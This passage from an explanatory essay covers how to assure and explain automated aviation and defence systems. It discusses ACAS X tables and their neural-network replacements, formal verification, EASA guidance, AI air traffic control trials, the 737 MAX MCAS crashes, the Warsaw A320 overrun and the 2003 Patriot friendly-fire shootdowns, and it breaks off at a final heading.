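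Flight tests can add little statistical evidence. Three hundred staged encounters without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. The tests are useful for checking whether real sensors, radios and pilots behave as they do in the simulator. This check matters more than usual for ACAS X because its table was derived from a model of how aircraft move. If the testers' simulator used the same model, the table would perform well in simulation even if the model were wrong.

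The table is also finite and never changes, unlike most learned controllers, so a program can check every entry against a rule such as "never turn towards an intruder on the left". Engineers can explain how the table was produced and search all of it for mistakes, even though they can't explain each entry. This partly replaces the design inspection that the table's opacity prevents.

### Forty-five networks in place of the table

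Much of that advantage disappears when engineers have to fit the table into a small aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Katz and colleagues describe 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Together they need less than 3 MB. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and outputs an estimated cost for each advisory.

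A network gives an answer for every combination of distances, angles and speeds, including those between the table's fixed entries. Katz and colleagues say the networks sometimes outperformed the table for this reason. But it also means nobody can test every input, and the researchers regard 1.5 million simulated encounters as not enough to rule out faults.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table. Where the table's advice is "clear of conflict", the networks gave the same advice in 92% to 99% of states. Where its advice is a turn, they matched it in only 57% to 70%. An overall accuracy figure would hide this gap, because most states need no action. The networks are therefore poor copies of the table where it matters most. However, the comparison counts every difference equally, so a strong left turn in place of a weak one counts as much as a turn the wrong way,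 and the figures don't show how many of the mismatches would be dangerous.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex is a program that can prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range. It works on networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fixing which units are "on" (passing a number through) and which are "off" reduces the network to linear equations, which a standard method called simplex can solve. The difficulty is that each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2^300 ways to set them.

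Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by working out which units the input range has already settled. For example, to prove that a tiny network computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 2 when x is between 1 and 2, it can use the fact that the first unit must be on and the second must be off. The output is therefore x, which cannot exceed 2, so Reluplex doesn't need to try the other three combinations. In the real networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units into separate cases often settled the rest.

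The program searches for an input that breaks the stated property. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property. One example reads, in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distance ρ in feet, bearing θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds v in feet per second:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
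⟹ C(clear of conflict) > min C(any turn)

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, in just under eight hours. They left out three networks for encounters in which the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation, when carrying on may be reasonable.

The property is also narrow. Two aircraft approaching each other at those speeds close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even a strong, immediate turn would move the drone only about 20 feet to the side in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but it doesn't establish that the network would have ordered a turn early enough to help.

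None of the ten properties states that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other work to prove that. A proof about the network also takes the inputs as given, so it offers no protection against a faulty sensor. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and although Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding error small, they acknowledged that these do not strictly guarantee a correct result.

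Reluplex ran out of time on one property altogether and on four networks for another. It also found a violation. Under one rule, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", a network should either continue with "weak left" or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which a network did neither. The network's advisory differed from the table's for that input, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues later confirmed that the table itself follows the rule.

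A different property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and much slower. The researchers decided that the networks were acceptable and the expectation was wrong, because the system has a strong bias towards repeating its previous advisory. They may well be right, but when a system breaks a rule and nobody can tell why, engineers have to judge without help from the proof whether to correct the system or the rule.

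When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties on the table, four failed for at least one previous advisory. They conclude that properties proved for the networks do not always hold for the table that the networks approximate, and they raise the same question of which should count as the truth. The discrepancy may be smaller than it sounds. Two of the four properties failed only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not tested. The other two concern the size of the scores, but the compressed tables that Boniol and colleagues checked store only the chosen advisory, so their tests may not have covered quite the same properties. It is still unclear whether the table or the networks should count as the truth, because the table was calculated and nobody wrote down what each entry should be.

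### Checking the network against the table

If the table is the accepted reference, engineers can try to prove that a network always agrees with it, which would be more complete than proving ten separate properties. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposed a simple way to do this. A rounding step in front of the network moves each input to the nearest point on a fixed grid. The network then receives only a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them.

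*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, builds on this idea. The researchers trained networks on simplified, open-source versions of the collision avoidance tables, ran every grid point through them, and stored the correct advice wherever a network got it wrong. In use, the system first checks the stored corrections for the current state, and uses the network if it finds none. The combination agrees with the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, because a worse network only needs a longer list of corrections.

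For horizontal turns, the networks were right in 99.65% of states, and the whole system takes up under 5 MB. For vertical manoeuvres, they were right in 97.77% of states, and the system takes up 223 MB, almost all of it for corrections. Both systems would fit in a current flight computer. A production version would be considerably larger, because the simplified tables leave out a great deal. The horizontal table, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

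The guarantee applies only at the grid points. Between them, the system uses the advice for the nearest point, whereas the original design blended the values of neighbouring points. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions instead of points, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

An engineer could verify the delivery drone's guard by hand, but a Safety Net falls back on the table, which is no easier to explain than before. The method transfers people's existing confidence in the table to a smaller system, along with any mistakes in the table.

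Boniol and colleagues question whether networks are needed. They compressed the tables with binary decision diagrams, which work like decision trees with identical branches merged. Many branches merge because neighbouring states usually have the same advice. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with exactly the same advice at every grid point. This illustrates Rudin's point that people may use a black box when they don't need one. The diagrams are still too large to read, since one has over 480,000 nodes, but engineers can check them completely. Their main weakness is that they discard the expected costs, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh up several intruders at once, so for now they can replace the table only when there is a single intruder.

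### What EASA asks for

These methods fit EASA's learning assurance, particularly its requirement for a numerical bound on performance with unseen inputs. EASA acknowledges that the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that checking every grid point removes the problem because it leaves no unseen inputs.

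That works for a system with a handful of inputs. EASA also expects test data to cover the whole range of conditions in which a system will operate, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with each added condition. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the combinations that cannot matter. For example, two aircraft cannot collide if they are far apart in altitude and only seconds from passing each other. On a vertical collision avoidance system, this method cut the space to be tested by about 60% and listed the remaining gaps in coverage. Stefani and colleagues stress that having a test in every part of the space is necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a single test can miss a nearby fault.

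EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes between explanations for developers and accident investigators, who need to find out how a system produced its outputs and can take weeks to do so, and explanations for crews, who need information they can understand and use while the system is running. The demands on explainability are also greater at EASA's Level 2, where a person and an AI work together, than at Level 1, where AI assists a person.

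Collision avoidance shows why pilots and investigators need different information. A pilot who hears an order to climb has no time to consider expected costs. It helps more to have learned in training when the system can be wrong and what to do then. An investigator has time to examine the decision and, if the aircraft recorded the state, can look up the same table entry, see how close the alternatives were, and recalculate the entry with different assumptions.

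The rules are still in draft. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found no certification method for machine learning. EASA has since formally proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* discusses. In 2026 it opened a consultation on a third version of its concept paper, which extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

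### A learning air traffic controller, partly hypothetical

Collision avoidance is a last resort that acts for a few seconds, whereas air traffic control keeps aircraft apart for hours at a time. Project Bluebird, a British research programme, is exploring how to assess AI for air traffic control. It brings together the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing UK airspace. The project has built a detailed simulation of that airspace.

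*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes Machine Basic Training, an examination for AI agents adapted from the practical tests in NATS's five-month basic course for new controllers. An agent controls simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors watch and write a report on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor then rates each as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To test whether instructors could judge software fairly, the researchers had at least seven of them grade the same 19 recordings, which mixed human trainees and agents. The instructors agreed reasonably well, and at least as well on the agents as on the trainees.

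Two agents took the test in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for the most efficient safe set of routes. Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon was unsatisfactory in all but coordination. The developers then revised Hawk's rules in response to the instructors' comments. One change made Hawk detect conflicts earlier. In August 2025, Hawk was satisfactory in every area except safety.

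Both agents kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically throughout the first round, as controllers must. They failed on safety because trainees also have to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep the aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the controller says nothing more. The instructors noted six occasions on which Hawk had not done this. Because the instructors judged technique as well as results, they could spot a risky method before it caused an incident, without any explanation from the agent.

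The test is much weaker as statistical evidence. Ninety minutes without a failure only supports the claim that the agent fails at most twice an hour. Such weak evidence hardly matters for human trainees, because examiners know from long experience how people who pass these tests go on to perform, and because more training follows. Nobody has that experience with AI agents, and a learned agent could handle three exercises like an expert and then do something in the fourth that no trainee would.

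*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a partly fictional case study in assurance that addresses this problem, but its agent is real. The agent learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score as feedback. It scores higher for keeping aircraft apart and close to their planned routes, and for not giving too many instructions. It is a small network, with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, but its decisions are still opaque.

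The case study then describes this agent as having passed Machine Basic Training and advising a human controller on live traffic over London. It states that the live trial is hypothetical, and the pass appears to be hypothetical too. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents took part in the two rounds of 2025, and the case study at one point raises the question of whether the learning agent should be assessed in the same way.

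The difficulties it describes are realistic. The controller would need a reason within seconds, in the language of air traffic control. One candidate is a contrastive explanation, such as "the agent turned aircraft A because B was closing from the right, and would not have done so had B been 5 nautical miles further away". Another is a warning when the agent's estimate of its future reward suddenly drops, but nobody has yet established how expected reward relates to danger. Explanations also take attention away from the traffic, while a controller who only monitors good advice may gradually lose track of the situation.

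Developers would want to know which parts of the score drove the agent's behaviour, and the regulator would want evidence in terms of the standards that human controllers meet. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan for instructors to grade another agent on interpretability, defined as standard phraseology and logical coherence. An agent could do well on both and still give reasons unrelated to its decision.

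## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hidden function that overrode its pilots

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX was ordinary software that its designers could fully explain, unlike ACAS X, whose advice even its designers cannot explain entry by entry. Pilots could not explain MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners while their pilots tried to raise them. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Of the sources of opacity described earlier, secrecy and lack of training applied here, and disclosure can remedy them.

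### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, adds that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

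MCAS corrected the feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser themselves, to "trim" the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the column. The function worked as follows:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
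3. The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using them also reset MCAS.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

If the sensor was working, its reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its original position. But MCAS could repeat its nose-down commands indefinitely if the sensor was stuck on a high reading. KNKT calculated that two full commands without correction would move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

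On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts electric nose-down trim. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back towards a stall. The pilots could still disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches located between them, but they then had to adjust the trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### Lion Air 610

The day before the first crash, engineers in Bali fitted the aircraft with a replacement left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. The captain compared the instruments, saw that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. After 12 MCAS activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds,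 the captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When he turned the motor back on, the nose-down trim returned, so he turned it off again. The aircraft reached Jakarta safely, but his log entry mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the switches.

The crew that took off the next morning, 29 October 2018, faced the same false reading. The stick shaker started, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. They reported a flight control problem to air traffic control and asked for their altitude and speed. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took just over a minute to find it.

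MCAS first activated when the crew raised the flaps. They soon extended them again, which stopped MCAS, but nobody had told them that the position of the flaps mattered. When they raised the flaps a second time, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose up after each activation, which took longer than the activation itself. In one cycle, MCAS moved the stabiliser about 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back.

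He then sent for an engineer who was on board and, soon afterwards, handed over control without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. At that point the trim setting was 5.4 units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down and zero is the limit. The flight recorder shows what followed in less than a minute:

| Nose-down trim by MCAS | Trim setting reached | First officer's pull on the column | Nose-up trim by first officer |
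| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not stated | 1 second |
| 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb | 5 seconds, in two presses |
| 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb | 2 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb | 2 seconds |

The pull eventually reached 103 pounds, while the regulations allow 75 pounds for a short time with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing also meant the MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Because of an error in a supplier's software, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. Pilots who knew the message from older 737s could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed. According to KNKT, the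 message would also have led the engineers in Jakarta to the faulty sensor the night before the crash.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included the cutout switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, and the stick shaker started. The recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew countered with electric trim and used the cutout switches, but found they could not trim by hand. The switches stop MCAS but leave the stabiliser where it was. All 157 people on board died.

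Investigators disagreed about how to explain the crash. Flightradar24 reports that Ethiopia's investigators named the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause in their final report, and that the American and French investigators published separate comments, which is highly unusual. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. The objection is reasonable, but it does little to excuse the design, because designers have to allow for how pilots behave when several alarms sound at once.

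### What the regulator knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but not everyone there knew how powerful it had become. According to a government inspector general's findings, reported by the aviation news service AIN (2020), Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore concentrated on features it considered riskier, such as the engines. Boeing submitted its formal risk assessments for MCAS more than four years into a five-year certification process.

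The original design of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights showed that MCAS needed more authority at low speed. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff and updated one description of the system, but not the safety assessment for the stabiliser. KNKT concludes that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA also bears some responsibility for pilots not knowing about MCAS, because it accepted Boeing's proposal to leave the system out of the manual. Boeing had argued that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures would cover a failure.

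### How much disclosure could have done

KNKT believes that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of recovering. The Lion Air crew might have left the flaps out. But one crew landed safely without knowing about MCAS, and another crashed after the FAA had issued its warning. Three flights are too few to measure the benefit of disclosure, though they show that a written procedure was not enough.

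Comparing the two sensors would have been more effective. Their readings differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so even a crude comparison could have kept MCAS from activating. The pilots would still have had to deal with a false stall warning, but crews had managed that before. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 include 26 flights on older 737s in which the stick shaker activated, mostly because of sensor faults. In 25 of them, the crew turned back, diverted or continued to the destination. The records do not include the crew's decision on the other flight.

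Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the category below "hazardous". This classification did not require Boeing to trace what a single fault could lead to. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. KNKT estimated from the Lion Air fault that the sensors failed about once in a million hours, which meets the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. An estimate from one failure is very uncertain, and the record of older 737s suggests a rate nearer once in 10 million hours. Both rates are far above the limit for failures that destroy an aircraft, which is once in a billion hours.

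The classification depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react. In its simulator tests, the stabiliser moved by only 0.6 degrees, and Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms one would trigger. Engineers discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim the aircraft fully each time. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The NTSB's recommendations included better methods of checking such assumptions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

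The secrecy did most damage to the safety case by undermining the pilots' role. Boeing relied on them as the safeguard against an MCAS failure but did not give them the information they needed to recognise one. Even with disclosure, the design would have been weak. There were also failures outside Boeing, including the sensor's faulty calibration, the incomplete log entry and poor coordination in the cockpit. KNKT listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

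### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the aircraft in several ways:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
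- The "AOA DISAGREE" message works on every MAX.
- The two flight computers check each other's trim commands. Boeing and the FAA added this after their review found another, extremely unlikely, computer fault that pilots would have had to correct quickly.

Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX again. The FAA required a check of both sensors on each aircraft and tests of the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

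Only two of the seven safety issues on the FAA's list mainly concerned what pilots saw or how they responded. The FAA required that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew performed a procedure. This remedy is stronger than disclosure because it protects even a crew that has forgotten the training.

### Warsaw, 1993: when the brakes would not start

MCAS acted against its pilots' commands, whereas the software on the Airbus A320 that flew as Lufthansa 2904 delayed its pilots' commands. Deploying spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) or reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous, so the software kept both locked until it detected that the aircraft had landed. The official Polish report, transcribed on a University of Bielefeld (1996) website, sets out the conditions. The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear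 or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. Reverse thrust required that load on both sides, whatever the wheel speed. The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition.

On 14 September 1993 the crew approached Warsaw about 20 knots faster than usual because other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind. They banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along a wet 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilot tried the brakes without effect and asked his colleague to help. He also selected full reverse thrust, which did not work either. According to an engineering analysis on the University of Bielefeld site, the extra speed kept much of the weight on the wings, while the tyres slid on the water without spinning up.

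The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. When the pilot selected reverse thrust, the aircraft was 1,112 metres along the runway and moving at 84 metres per second. If it had slowed from that moment at 2.1 metres per second squared, the average the investigators calculated for the landing roll, it would have needed another 84² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,700 metres, and stopped at about the end of the runway. This estimate is rough because the brakes might have gripped poorly at first, but it suggests that the delay mattered.

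The investigators said the cause was the crew's decisions, including continuing with a tailwind well over the limit. They added that the design had restricted the crew's use of the braking systems and that the crew could not override the lock, even in an emergency.

### Requirements for a system that can overrule people

If a system can refuse or reverse a person's action, its developer should disclose when it will do so, what it will do and how to stop it. For MCAS, this would have taken a few sentences: "With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a high reading from one sensor will push the nose down. This can happen again five seconds after you stop trimming. Pulling back will not stop it, but extending the flaps or using the cutout switches will." The regulator needs the same information, plus the size of each action and notice of any change to it. Writing the conditions down also helps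 people think of useful questions, such as what happens if the one sensor fails. A developer could test the disclosure by asking ordinary pilots to read it and predict what the aircraft will do.

A person whose command has no effect also needs to see why. In Warsaw, a message such as "no load on left wheels" would have corrected the crew's belief that they had landed properly, and might have prompted them to take off again, which the investigators thought was still possible. Such a message is easy to make faithful because the software has already tested the condition it reports. But nine seconds is very little time, and another message can make things worse for a crew already handling several alarms. On the Lion Air flight, one message identifying the faulty sensor would have been more useful than separate warnings about its effects.

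People also need a way to take back control that works with the time and strength they have. The cutout switches only partly met this need, because they could leave pilots with a badly trimmed aircraft and a trim wheel they could not turn. The redesigned MCAS comes closer, since pilots can always overpower it with the column. An override is harder to justify for the A320's spoilers and reverse thrust, because it would let a pilot deploy them in flight by mistake. A developer who keeps a lock to prevent this has to show that it recognises every real landing, including one on a flooded runway with one set of wheels down first.

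## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: classifications the crews could not check

The Lion Air pilots could feel MCAS working against them, but the crew of a Patriot battery, part of the US Army's main air defence system, sees the sky only as symbols on a screen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot computers labelled two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, and Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three airmen.

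A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch the displays. The computer classifies each object the radar detects by comparing its flight path and other features with criteria that engineers programmed. It does not use machine learning. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

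*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. Patriot defends much lower and busier airspace than Safeguard did, so it has more chances to mistake one object for another. The Army's original guidance in the 1980s was to avoid automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles too quickly for people to control each step.

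### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first shootdown. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. A symbol on a nearby Patriot battery's display indicated to its crew that such a missile was coming straight at them.

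Friendly aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers a radio challenge with a code. The Tornado did not answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentions the time only in passing. But Hawley's team had read the American inquiries, and the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement.

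The crew did not know that very broad criteria made the symbol weak evidence of an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had written the criteria to cover such missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reports that the crew could have narrowed the criteria by hand at the console, but battalion headquarters never sent instructions to do so.

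The Patriot crew also did not know why the IFF reply was missing. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF device had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Tornado's crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Patriot could also have checked for a second, unencrypted type of code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded those codes. They might not have helped, because a failed power supply could have stopped both replies.

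The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy considers that link too slow for checking a target during an apparent attack.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready", but this simple safeguard failed within days.

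On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official findings. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted the headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the others' operators more confident.

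Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the unit earlier in the war, drew on unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). According to those sources, the second battery's display showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. An officer at headquarters then ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order therefore led straight to a launch, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

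The official summary says that headquarters ordered the launch and that operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says instead that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, using its own seeker, looked for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. This would explain how a jet was mistaken for something much faster, which the official summary does not. But Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can reconstruct the events with confidence.

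The MIT physicist Postol suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft could create a false target between them. If so, the batteries' agreement was poor evidence that the missile was real, because the same cause had misled both.

### How often the labels were wrong

Hawley found that prewar tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify objects. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not reflect the findings. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, sharing this experience with units in Kuwait could have reduced the problem.

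Crews in Kuwait saw false tracks hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). Soldiers often had only unreliable mobile phones to check the tracks with other batteries. Riggs heard the manufacturer's trainer explain that the false tracks could not be reproduced for practice.

Even a small error rate matters when real missiles are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose Patriot classified all nine missiles correctly:

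| Flights misclassified as ballistic missiles | False labels | Share of missile labels that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |

If there were 200 false tracks from all causes, fewer than one label in 20 would be right. Crews evidently rejected most of the false ones, but two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on were friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only one of the 11 that Patriot had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

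An unreliable label can still justify firing. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of MIT student slides (Bertuccelli, 2004), estimates that missing a missile would lead to thousands of deaths, and hitting a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten. Suppose only one label in 20 is right, a real missile would kill 1,000 people, and every false track is an aircraft with two people on board. Holding fire would then lead to 50 deaths on average, and firing to about two. This supports firing at apparent ballistic missiles when there is no time to learn more, but the argument is much weaker for anti-radiation missiles, which mainly threaten the radar and the people near it.

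### What each failure contributed

The British inquiry was most certain about the broken IFF device, because a reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. It also thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had had a better picture of the surrounding airspace. The broad criteria were dangerous mainly in combination with these failures, because under them an IFF reply was the main thing that distinguished a descending friendly aircraft from a target.

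US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it blamed the aircraft's IFF device and found that the crew had followed the rules. This explanation is fair to the crew but omits the criteria, the missing codes and the absent communications equipment. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted IFF system had often performed poorly in exercises, so the Army had reason not to treat a missing IFF reply as strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

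The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which made them less likely to question what they saw. Twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army's inquiry criticised the reliance on "rote drills". Personnel practices also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

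Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The evidence for this is hard to separate from the evidence about training, since soldiers who trust a label because they were told to are following their training. The Tornado case does not fit the definition neatly because there was a check, the IFF challenge, and its result supported the wrong conclusion. In the F/A-18 case, the officer's mistake about the firing mode may have mattered as much as any misplaced trust in the label.

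An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

Poor communications contributed to both shootdowns. The Tornado battery heard too little from other units, while the units in the F/A-18 case were in contact but passed on the same error. A more recent incident resembles the Tornado battery's problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew took it for a cruise missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw a friendly marking on a contact that the cruiser was treating as hostile. Others learned of the mistake while the cruiser could still fire.

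### Would an explanation have helped?

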